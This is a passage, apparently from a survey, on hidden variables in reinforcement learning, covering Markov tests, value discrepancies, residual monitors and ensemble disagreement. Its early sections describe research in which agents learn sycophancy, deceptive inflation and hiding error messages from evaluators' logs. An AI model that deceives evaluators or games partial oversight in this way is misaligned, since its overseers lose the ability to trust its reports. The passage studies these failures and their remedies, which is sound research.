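Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six families of language models. Without retraining the models, they supplied up to ten recent results before each new answer. The models reliably settled on honesty where the theory predicted it, often stuck with sycophancy when both approval rates were high, and switched back and forth when both were low. This pattern fits the theory, but repeating whatever just succeeded and switching after a failure would produce a similar one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the models represent honesty and agreement as a single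 scale.

### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

The learner can be wrong about the people who supply its rewards as well as about the environment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, the learner infers a reward function from their choices, and an algorithm optimises a policy for that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent sees the full state but the evaluators do not. For example, an assistant may run hundreds of commands while the evaluator reads only a log.

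Let τ be a complete record of one episode, G(τ) its true return, and O(τ) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator holds a belief B(τ′ | O(τ)) about what might really have happened, so the episode appears to be worth

G_obs(τ) = Σ_{τ′} B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′).

Lang and colleagues assume that people usually choose the episode that appears better, and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

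Pr(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(β[G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β measures how consistent the choices are. The standard learner assumes the same formula with G in place of G_obs, because it takes for granted that the evaluator saw everything. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so the learner can work backwards from the choice frequencies. The differences it recovers are those of G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns exactly how good each episode looks, up to a constant, and treats this as how good the episode is.

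In one of their examples, an agent has to install a software package. By default, the log records only errors, so it is empty both when the installation succeeds and when the agent skips it. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success but annoys the reader. Suppose a success is worth 6 (5 with the long log), a visible failure is worth −4, skipping is worth 0, and 90% of attempts succeed. The learned values then depend on how the evaluator interprets an empty log.

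| Action | True value | Learned value if the evaluator thinks 50% of empty logs are successes | Learned value if the evaluator thinks 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Install with the long log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

A sceptical evaluator teaches the agent to write long logs, and a trusting one teaches it to skip the installation. No level of trust teaches it the right action, because skipping always produces an empty log, while a default installation sometimes produces an error.

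Lang and colleagues call the two failures overjustification and deceptive inflation, and define both by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy overjustifies if it earns less true reward but evaluators underestimate it less. It inflates deceptively if it scores higher on the learned reward and evaluators overestimate it more. In another example, the agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the evaluator thinks this rarely happens, the agent learns to hide failed installations.

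A policy's apparent return equals its true return, plus the evaluator's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. When the learned optimum differs from the true optimum, the learned policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. If each episode always looks the same to the evaluator, the learned policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

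In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the agent changed its behaviour at the theory's predicted levels of trust in every case of the hidden-error example and in all but four cases of the logging example. The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they provide no evidence about how people interpret logs, because the evaluator followed the assumed formula exactly.

### When the feedback can be repaired

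If the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs, it could use the right formula and look for the return function that explains the choices. Lang and colleagues give the exact condition for this to work. Two return functions produce identical feedback if their expected values differ by the same constant under every belief the evaluator might form. The choices therefore determine the true return, up to a constant, only if no other return function built from rewards for individual states matches it in this way.

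The logging example meets the condition. The hidden-error example does not, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A learner could give an arbitrarily high value to success with hidden errors, balance it with a low value for ordinary success, and still explain every choice.

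In four test settings, two from each example, the standard learner never found the best policy. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. It failed in one hidden-error setting because of the remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other to luck. They also construct a case in which a learner given the beliefs can do worse than the standard learner, because some return functions that explain all the feedback lead to worse policies.

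When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Keeping these errors small is hard because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of modelling the evaluator's beliefs and, in a special case, proposes giving the reward model only what the evaluator saw. The reward model then no longer attributes the evaluator's judgement to details the evaluator did not see. But it still learns to score how things look, and would have to generalise correctly to judge a complete record.

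Other work changes what the evaluator knows. People often rate an interaction before they know its consequences, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences before collecting feedback. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that reads the whole record and penalises the agent for deception that a separate verifier confirms.

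### Hidden context in preference data

Even evaluators who see everything may disagree, for reasons the data often omit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unrecorded influences, such as who made the comparison, hidden context. The standard learner fits a single score to each answer, so it averages over the hidden context, much as a model of a machine averages over wear that no gauge records.

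The paper proves that the resulting ranking follows the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that the data contain every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70%, so the learner ranks B first although most people prefer A. Without C, A would come first. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the data include, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change that ranking.

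A Borda count also does not account for how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least two kinds of user, no method can learn from pairwise choices how options rank by average reward unless it has information about who made the choices.

 

Pairwise choices can also leave it unclear why people disagree. If half of all people always prefer A to B and the other half always prefer B, a data set with one comparison per person looks the same as one from people who choose by tossing a coin. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, and when it comes from forcing a choice on people who have no clear preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure pushes raters to judge by superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "unsure".

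One remedy is to model the groups directly. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own reward function, and lets their weights vary with the prompt. But a mixture model still needs data that can separate the groups. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden annotator types, and identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

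## Detecting that something is missing from the model

A missing variable usually leaves signs in the data, even if the learner's model can't explain them. If wear persists from one part to the next, past outcomes help predict later ones. Two methods of estimating value that should agree may give different answers. When the mix of machines changes, outcomes start to differ from predictions. Designers can test for all of these, but every test misses some kinds of hidden state.

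### Does history still help?

Suppose the factory runs every machine on Fast, wear never changes, and the model treats the quality of the last part as the state. After a good part, the next one is good with probability 0.89 if the part before the last was also good, but 0.68 if it was bad. After a bad part, these probabilities are 0.68 and 0.24. Earlier history still improves the prediction, so the last part's quality is not a Markov state.

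Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, built a statistical test on this idea. The hypothesis under test is that the next observation is independent of the past, given the present observation and action. One model predicts the next observation from the present step, and another works backwards from the present step to the previous one. If the present step contains everything relevant, the errors of the two models are unrelated and their product averages zero:

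E{[g(ω_{t+1}) − E(g(ω_{t+1}) | ω_t, a_t)] × [h(ω_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − E(h(ω_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) | ω_t, a_t)]} = 0.

g and h can be any functions. If both equal 1 for a good part and 0 for a bad one, the product averages 0.045 for the factory's machines. With three parts from each of 200 machines, chance alone would typically move the average by 0.011, so a test of this one product would detect the wear about 95% of the time.

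For Markov data, the average is zero if either the forward or the backward model is correct, so an error in only one of them doesn't cause false alarms. Shi and colleagues repeat the calculation for many random choices of g and h and for longer gaps between the steps. They reject the hypothesis if the largest result exceeds a threshold that Markov data would rarely reach. An analyst can then add an earlier step to the state and test again. If the test still rejects no matter how much history the state includes, a POMDP is probably the better description.

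*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) applies this test and a later version by Zhou and colleagues to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state contains blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action is the insulin dose. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the data were Markov. The last column gives the estimated return of a policy learned with each state, where values closer to zero are better.

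| Hours of history in the state | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, later test | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.8 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.6 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.2 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.9 |

At the usual 5% level, both tests reject one, two and three hours of history, but not four. This is strong evidence that one hour is too little, but weaker evidence that four is right. Eight hours gave nearly the same estimated return, and nobody tried the policies on patients. Shi warns that the 2020 test sometimes produces too many false alarms.

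Shi and colleagues also tested data from a simulated game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and an agent listens for it, hearing the wrong side 30% of the time. No fixed number of past sounds makes this process Markov. They report that the test rejected the Markov hypothesis almost every time when it had at least 100 episodes and the state included up to seven steps. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the false alarm rate stayed close to the level they had chosen.

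A simpler approach is to measure how much adding history reduces prediction error. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, did this with intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. Adding the previous step improved predictions at 13 of 17 time points, and adding one more improved them at 8 of 16. A third step brought no detectable gain, and any undetected gain was at most 2.4% of the prediction error. That limit is more informative than a nonsignificant test result alone. But because the method measures squared error, it can't detect when history changes only the spread of outcomes.

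*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) shows how unreliable such a score can be. A flexible model predicts the next observation from the present step, and a linear model then uses the two previous steps to predict the remaining error. The score is the share of that error that these earlier steps remove. Mysore added sensor noise that persisted over time to six simulated control tasks. The score should have risen as the noise became more persistent, but it rose in only 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm and fell in 8. Mysore's explanation is that the flexible model had already captured the pattern in the noise.

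The score also depended on the policy that produced the data. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, Mysore hid both velocities. The score was 0.42 under a trained policy but 0.002 under a random one, although the velocities were hidden in both cases. The near-zero scores under random policies in the noise experiments are also better read as failures to detect the problem, because those observations were not Markov either. Mysore instead treats them as a sign that the method avoids false alarms. The score was useful when it did detect missing information, since giving the CartPole policy the two previous observations raised its reward from 43 to the maximum of 500.

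### When the old policy hides the problem

In the example where Fast wears machines out, the cautious operator uses Fast on a random 10% of runs. Fast succeeds 89% of the time after a run on Slow and 82% after another run on Fast. This difference is evidence of wear, but a log of 1,000 runs would contain only about ten pairs of consecutive Fast runs, far too few to detect it. A reliable test would need around 20,000 runs.

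Detecting the difference would not be enough to correct the policy. A model that also takes the previous setting as an input would predict an 82% success rate for always using Fast, so planning with it would still select that policy, whose actual success rate ends at 20%.

*Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) gives an extreme example with two models of the same environment, where each action is left or right. In the first model, an episode earns a reward of 1 if its last action is left and 0 otherwise. The second is the same, except that an episode in which every action is right also earns 1. If the logged actions were chosen by coin toss and each episode has 20 actions, only about one episode in a million goes right every time. If the log contains no such episode, the two models fit it equally well. But for a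 policy that always goes right, the first model predicts a return of 0 and the second a return of 1.

If every machine in the log is sound, or every run is on Slow, the log contains no evidence of wear, and a Markov test would correctly pass it.

### Do two estimates of value agree?

An agent can estimate the value of an observation by averaging the full returns that followed it. It can also use one-step bootstrapping, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next observation. Unlike averaging full returns, one-step bootstrapping relies on the Markov property, because it assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant to later rewards.

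In the T-maze, suppose a policy goes up at the junction two times in three, reaching the goal earns 1, and there is no discounting. Averaging returns gives the blue start a value of ⅔ and the red start ⅓. One-step bootstrapping gives both ½, because the squares after the start look the same on both routes.

Allen and colleagues measure this gap with the lambda-discrepancy. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far an estimate relies on bootstrapping. The estimate with λ = 0 looks one step ahead, the one with λ = 1 uses the full return, and values in between mix returns of different lengths. If Q^λ(ω, a) is the estimated value of taking action a after observation ω, the discrepancy is

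Λ = ‖Q^{λ₁} − Q^{λ₂}‖,

a weighted measure of the gap over all observations and actions.

They prove that Λ is zero for every MDP, whatever the policy. They also prove that if any policy gives a non-zero Λ, then all policies do except a set of measure zero, so a policy chosen at random has probability zero of being an exception. In the T-maze, one exception is the policy that tosses a fair coin at the junction, because both start colours then have the same value. A policy close to this one has a non-zero Λ, but it may be too small to distinguish from estimation error.

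Some environments with hidden state have zero discrepancy under every policy, either because averaging is harmless and there is no problem to detect, or because the missing information matters but its effects cancel out. Allen and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which an agent sees two colours in turn and must go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. The reward can't be predicted from either colour alone, so every observation has an expected return of zero under both methods. Adding one bit of randomly designed memory almost always breaks the symmetry and reveals a discrepancy.

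The lambda-discrepancy responds only to hidden state that affects rewards, whereas a Markov test may also reject because of an irrelevant flickering light. But the lambda-discrepancy can miss a variable that affects rewards only under a policy the agent has not tried.

Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy as a training signal. Their agent had a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They gave it two value estimates with different λ and penalised the difference between them. They tested it on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, and two sizes of RockSample, a game in which the agent uses an unreliable sensor to find valuable rocks. Over 30 runs of each, the agent learned faster and ended with higher rewards than the same agent without the penalty. On the larger RockSample, agents without the penalty learned to leave immediately for a reward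 of 10 and never improved.

These results show that the discrepancy helps an agent learn what to remember, but not how often it would raise false alarms if used as a test. The theorems apply to converged value estimates, and two estimates can also differ because training is unfinished.

### Do outcomes match the predictions?

Residuals are the differences between what a model predicted and what happened. A monitor can track them while the agent is in use, so it can detect problems that could not be found in the log. But a residual is only available after the agent acts, whereas the agent can calculate disagreement between several models beforehand.

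Take the second plant, where 40% of machines are sound, and suppose each part comes from a different machine. The fixed model predicts that Fast will succeed 76% of the time, but the true rate is 48%. A monitor can compare these two rates by keeping running odds in favour of 48%. Each good part multiplies the odds by 0.48/0.76 = 0.63, and each bad part by 0.52/0.24 = 2.17. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises per run by

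0.48 ln(0.48/0.76) + 0.52 ln(0.52/0.24) ≈ 0.18.

Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 means raising the log odds by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 25 runs. If the model's rate were correct, the chance of the odds reaching 100 to 1 would be at most 1%, however long the test ran. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) studies tests that limit false alarms in this way when each outcome depends on the one before.

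Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the true rate were 74%, the same test would need about 4,300 runs, even if it were designed to look for exactly that rate. Slow drift can therefore do a lot of damage before it is detected, and a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may never detect it. Changes in the rate of rare outcomes are also hard to detect. If a model puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the test takes about 3,300 runs, by which time about three accidents will have happened.

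If the expected rate is unknown, the monitor can use a conformal threshold, which is computed from past residuals and needs no assumption about their distribution. With 99 past residuals, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is the 95th smallest. A new residual will exceed it at most 5% of the time if the old and new residuals are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

When past data already include the effects of the hidden state, those effects can look normal. Suppose the factory sets an alarm threshold on the number of bad parts among 20 from the same machine on Fast, chosen so that about 5% of machines in the original data exceed it. A sound machine makes about two bad parts and a worn one about 16. Since a fifth of the machines in the original data are worn, the threshold is about 17, and most worn machines don't trigger the alarm. If the share of worn machines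 rises to 60%, the share of all machines that trigger the alarm rises from about 4% to 12%. The monitor can detect that the mix has changed, but it's a poor way to find the worn machines.

World models with an internal state can use Bayesian surprise. The model predicts its next internal state, then revises that prediction after the new observation arrives. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the revised and predicted distributions. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measured it in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks. They ran 15,000 steps at each noise level and found that surprise rose as they added more noise to the sensors.

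Their agent responds to high surprise by ignoring sensors. At each step it looks for the set of sensors that gives the least surprise and acts on those alone. They tested it in 72 driving settings with up to five failed sensors, always leaving at least one working. In the stop-sign task, it kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed. An agent with only one sensor rejects badly corrupted images and relies on the model's predictions.

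Rejecting surprising observations would be harmful if the surprise came from hidden state. When a worn machine produces bad parts, the observations are right and the model is wrong. An agent that rejected those observations would discard its only evidence of wear. Surprise alone cannot distinguish a faulty observation from a faulty model, so the designer needs another source of evidence, such as a second sensor or an inspection.

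### A changed environment or a missing variable

An alarm may mean that the environment has changed or that the model has always lacked a variable. The odds test above can fail to distinguish these cases if all the parts come from the same machine. On a worn machine, the odds reach 100 to 1 after about nine runs, even if 80% of machines are still sound. About one machine in five would therefore trigger the alarm, although the factory had not changed.

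Comparing several parts from each of many machines distinguishes between the explanations. The table shows the average residual on Fast and the covariance between two residuals from the same machine, which is positive if they tend to be above or below average together.

| What is happening | Average residual | Covariance within a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right and all machines are alike | 0 | 0 |
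| The model omits wear, and 80% of machines are still sound | 0 | 0.078 |
| All machines have become equally worse, with a success rate of 48% | −0.28 | 0 |
| The model omits wear, and only 40% of machines are now sound | −0.28 | 0.118 |

A change-point test is used to find when the environment's behaviour changed. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests for changes within recent data, using windows of different lengths. In simulations with a change at step 50, the test became more powerful as the window included more data from before the change. When the change was abrupt, the estimated change times clustered around step 50.

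A constant hidden variable would not trigger a test like this, because the process behaves the same way throughout. But a new policy can trigger it even if the environment's rules stay the same. Where Fast wears machines out, its success rate falls from 88.5% to 45% when the share of runs on Fast rises from 10% to 90%, so the test would report a change soon after the new policy began. Going back to the old policy would show whether the rules had changed. If they had not, Fast's success rate would return to 88.5% once the machines had recovered.

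### Why a log cannot rule out confounding

In the earlier example where the operator could see the wear, Fast succeeded 86.5% of the time in the log but would succeed 55% of the time if the agent used it on every machine. Suppose a dispatcher assigns each part to a random machine. Successive parts are then independent, so the log passes any Markov test, its lambda-discrepancy is zero, and the model's predictions match the log perfectly.

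Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if a log has the Markov property, then every hidden variable that influenced the actions must be memoryless, meaning that it depends on the past only through the observed state. The main condition is that different influences do not cancel out exactly. A Markov test can therefore provide evidence against persistent confounders, such as a patient's social circumstances, but it can't rule out memoryless ones.

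A small amount of data from another source can reveal an omission that the log would not reveal however large it grew. If the factory used Fast on randomly chosen machines, the odds in favour of a 55% success rate over an 86.5% one would reach 100 to 1 after about 16 runs. The factory could also inspect the machines. Typically, nine or ten of every ten that the operator chose to run on Fast would be sound, compared with none or one of every ten run on Slow. Another test is to compare operators who receive machines at random. If Fast succeeds more often for some operators than for others, they may be using information missing from the log to decide when to use it, or they may differ in skill.

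A randomised trial has to last long enough for the actions to change the hidden state. One run on each of 16 machines would reveal the operator's selection but not the wear caused by using Fast repeatedly on the same machine.

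## What ensembles of models can and cannot reveal

Many agents check a prediction before acting on it by using an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately. If the models' predictions differ widely, the agent treats the prediction as unreliable. This disagreement is a good sign that the models have seen too little data, but it often misses hidden state because models that all omit the same variable tend to agree.

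### How agents use disagreement

The members of an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same log. They differ because the designer gives each one different random starting weights, and either a different order of training examples or a different bootstrap resample. A bootstrap resample of 1,000 logged runs is made by drawing 1,000 runs at random with repeats allowed, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The members make nearly the same predictions where the log contains many similar cases, but their predictions spread out where it contains few, because each member extrapolates differently.

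The simplest use of an ensemble is to plan with the average prediction. A policy then has to score well under most of the members, so an optimiser can less easily exploit errors specific to one model. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members. If five members have independent errors of about 0.1, their average has an error of about 0.045, but if all five predictions are too high by 0.28, the average is also too high by 0.28.

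Two methods from 2020 use ensembles to make policies more cautious. Both are for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot collect more data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that the return predicted with the penalised rewards is never higher than the real return if u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action. The proof requires a severe penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u is the share of probability that the model misplaces, λ is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. Misplacing 1% of the probability at a step then subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1. In practice the designer tunes λ, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that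 their estimate u "lacks theoretical guarantees".

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, end a simulated episode when it enters unknown territory. They measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two members' predictions of the next state:

disc(s, a) = max_{i,j} ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖,

where f_i is member i's prediction. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. An optimiser therefore learns to avoid actions that the ensemble disagrees about.

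Both methods worked well on simulated walking and running robots. Yu and colleagues found that the penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 data sets, although scores often varied widely between training runs. Kidambi and colleagues found that policies in several tasks got worse after a few hundred updates without HALT. With HALT, the policies improved almost steadily, and the predicted return never rose far above the real one. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64 across the 12 data sets and MOPO averaged 37.

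Caution can also prevent an agent from using good data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty, but notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the log contains expert behaviour. In the original tests, on a log of a hopping robot that mixed data from a fully trained policy and a weaker one, MOPO scored 24, while imitating the log scored 112.

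Later work refined both ideas. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the penalties were better at identifying errors in the model than cases far from the data. The two differ because a model can be accurate in places the log does not cover. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends simulated episodes much as MOReL does, but with a final reward of zero instead of a large negative one.

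### Why models that omit the same variable agree

According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty due to limited data. The machine example shows what this measure leaves out.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 Fast runs, each on a different machine, and 80% of the machines were sound. Models fitted to bootstrap resamples of this log estimate Fast's success rate at about 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.0135 across models. Every model also predicts about 0.76 at the second plant, where Fast succeeds only 48% of the time. The error there is 0.28, roughly 20 times the standard deviation. With 100,000 logged runs, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.001, but the error would still be 0.28.

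The models also disagree about Fast by the same amount at both plants, because their only input is the setting. MOReL would never send the simulation to HALT, since the log contains plenty of Fast runs. A larger ensemble would not help, because every member would learn the same rate from the log.

If the 1,000 runs came from 50 machines with 20 runs each, the designer could reveal some of the uncertainty by resampling whole machines instead of single runs. Some resamples would then contain more worn machines than others, and the standard deviation would be about 0.04. This figure more accurately measures how well the log establishes the average success rate, but it provides no information about the mix of machines at another plant.

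MOPO's original penalty uses the standard deviation of predicted outcomes rather than disagreement between members. Each member predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation, and u is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. It includes the effect of wear, which the models treat as noise. But u is larger for Slow, which wear does not affect, than for Fast: √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 compared with √(0.76 × 0.24) = 0.43. With λ = 1, the penalty therefore increases Fast's predicted advantage from 0.16 to 0.22.

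*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) reports a similar problem in a driving simulator. A teacher that could see every vehicle guided a learner that could not, and the guidance became stronger when five models disagreed about the learner's next observation. In the hardest version, each nearby vehicle had a 50% chance of being hidden at each step. Hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both the models' inputs and the observations they had to predict, so the models could agree without having any information about those vehicles. In the training run that Haklidir examined, guidance was close to its minimum for 94% of the steps. Reducing guidance at a fixed rate, without an ensemble, gave better results.

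Haklidir suggests training the models to predict the full state, which the teacher can see, but did not test this, and it may not be enough. Suppose the factory measured wear during training and the models learned to predict it from the setting. They would all learn that 80% of machines were sound, so disagreement between them would not reveal the uncertainty about any one machine. A model that predicted the spread of possible conditions would reveal it.

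### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether a robot could use disagreement to detect that the physics around it had changed. In their simulated task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The world model, DINO-WM, uses a fixed encoder to turn each camera image into numerical features. A predictor then uses the features of the last three frames and the actions to predict the features of the next frame. The predictor also receives the pusher's position and velocity as numbers, but its only information about the block comes from the images.

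They trained three predictors of the same design on resampled episodes. To measure errors in physical units, they trained another small network to read the block's position from the features. They then ran 200 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the physics changed partway through one of them. The models predicted one step at a time from real frames, so their inputs could contain evidence of the change.

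The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its level in the unchanged simulation.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding when it would normally have stopped. The error almost tripled and the residual doubled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged simulations went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The figures for the shove are from the moment it happened, before the models' inputs contained any evidence of it. Two steps later the inputs showed the displaced block, yet disagreement was only 0.74 times its normal level.

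A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level, the largest increase from any of the changes. A robot that used disagreement to decide how cautious to be would therefore be more cautious under new lighting than on a slippery floor.

In normal conditions, disagreement tended to rise when the block moved farther. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen there too. When Khan and Šiljak compared steps in which the block had moved similar distances, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor at every distance.

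To find the cause, they tested whether the encoder's features contained any sign of the slippery floor. A simple classifier that received the features of three frames from each floor picked out the slippery one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The information was available, so the predictors were probably not using it.

To check this, they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, the block typically travelled 46 pixels over three frames, so this removed a lot of information. Yet the prediction error of the published version of DINO-WM fell by 2.5%, and the errors of the three new predictors rose by only 2–3%. When the earlier frames came from a different episode, errors rose by 6–65%. The predictors therefore used the earlier frames but made almost no use of how the block moved between them.

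Khan and Šiljak attribute this to the training data. Every training episode had the same friction, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it. The current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame, so the predictors could fit the data well without using the block's motion. They argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem, because its members would still not use this evidence, but they did not test one. They expect that training with several levels of friction would fix this case, but the robot might then encounter some other change that was missing from the training data.

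Disagreement among the models did help separate hard one-step predictions from easy ones when the physics stayed the same. Its rank correlation with the size of the error was 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. But planners usually simulate many steps without seeing new frames, and by the fifteenth simulated step the correlation had dropped to 0.22.

The study covers one task and one world model, with only three ensemble members trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. More training might change the absolute levels of disagreement, but the main comparisons are ratios, which depend less on those levels. The published model also failed to account for the block's motion. The network that estimated the block's position was not very accurate, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels compared with 7.9 for the models. Correcting for this increased the effect of the slippery floor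 from 2.79 to 3.04 times the normal error.

### Simulations that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement can also mislead when the environment has not changed. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the world model used by Dreamer, an agent that learns from camera images. The model summarises past images and actions in an internal state. It can simulate the future by predicting each internal state from the one before, and Dreamer trains its policy inside these simulations.

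The experiment used five training runs of the model on each of four simulated robot tasks, with an added ensemble of five predictors. Each trained model simulated 50 steps from the ten starting states where the predictors disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. The same actions were run in the real simulator to see where the robot's body would actually have gone.

When a simulation began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level found in familiar states, while the error in the robot's position kept growing. In simulations that began in familiar states, the error also grew while disagreement stayed low. A method like MOReL, which stops a simulation when disagreement is high, would have let most of these simulations continue as they became less accurate.

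Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor. The simulation drifts towards internal states that were common in training, even if the real robot would end up somewhere else, and the predictors agree on those states because they have plenty of data about them. Plots of the simulated paths fit this account, though the paper describes them as observations, not definitive evidence. Part of the fall in disagreement may also be a statistical effect, since starting states chosen for their extreme disagreement would tend to be followed by less extreme ones anyway, but this would not explain why the error grew.

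Without new images, the simulations also consistently overestimated rewards, although the model's reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image at every step. A trained policy spends much of its time in rewarding states, so the familiar states that the simulations drift towards may also be high-reward ones. An optimiser could then favour a policy because the model wrongly predicts that the robot will recover from its mistakes.

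Khan and Šiljak looked for the same attractor in their own model and did not find it. Disagreement rose at a roughly steady rate over 50 simulated steps. Dreamer's model learns its internal state along with the dynamics, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder. Unlike the other study, Khan and Šiljak's did not deliberately start in unfamiliar states. But in both studies, disagreement was a poor guide to the error of a long simulation.

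Neither result shows that MOPO and MOReL fail on the tasks they were designed for. Those tasks give the model a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. Berger and colleagues also tested an ensemble of this kind on a running robot. When it started in an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and disagreement stayed high, which is the warning an agent needs. But that ensemble received every variable it needed. If one had been missing, its members could have agreed on a wrong answer, as they do in the machine example.

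### Models built to disagree about the hidden state

An ensemble can reveal uncertainty about a hidden variable if its members make different assumptions about that variable. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) build such an ensemble for logs with confounding. Each member is a compatible world, meaning one that would produce the same distribution of logged data as the real world. It specifies the possible values of the hidden variable, how common they are, how they influenced the logged actions and how they affect what happens next.

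The simplest example has two worlds. In one, the hidden variable never varies and the old policy picked actions at random. In the other, the variable has two equally common values and the old policy responded to them. Both worlds produce the same record of actions and rewards, but the best action differs between them.

Another example is the pair of factories with identical logs, where the operator responded to wear in the first and tossed a coin in the second. An ordinary ensemble trained on either log would estimate Fast's success rate at 0.865, with little disagreement among its members. An ensemble that included a model of each factory would predict that running every machine on Fast succeeds at a rate of 0.55 in the first and 0.865 in the second.

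Pace and colleagues call this third kind of uncertainty delphic, after its ambiguity. Let Q be the estimated value of an action, w a compatible world and θ the parameters fitted within that world. The total variance is then

Var(Q) = E_w[E_θ(Var(Q | θ, w))] + E_w[Var_θ(E(Q | θ, w))] + Var_w(E(Q | w)).

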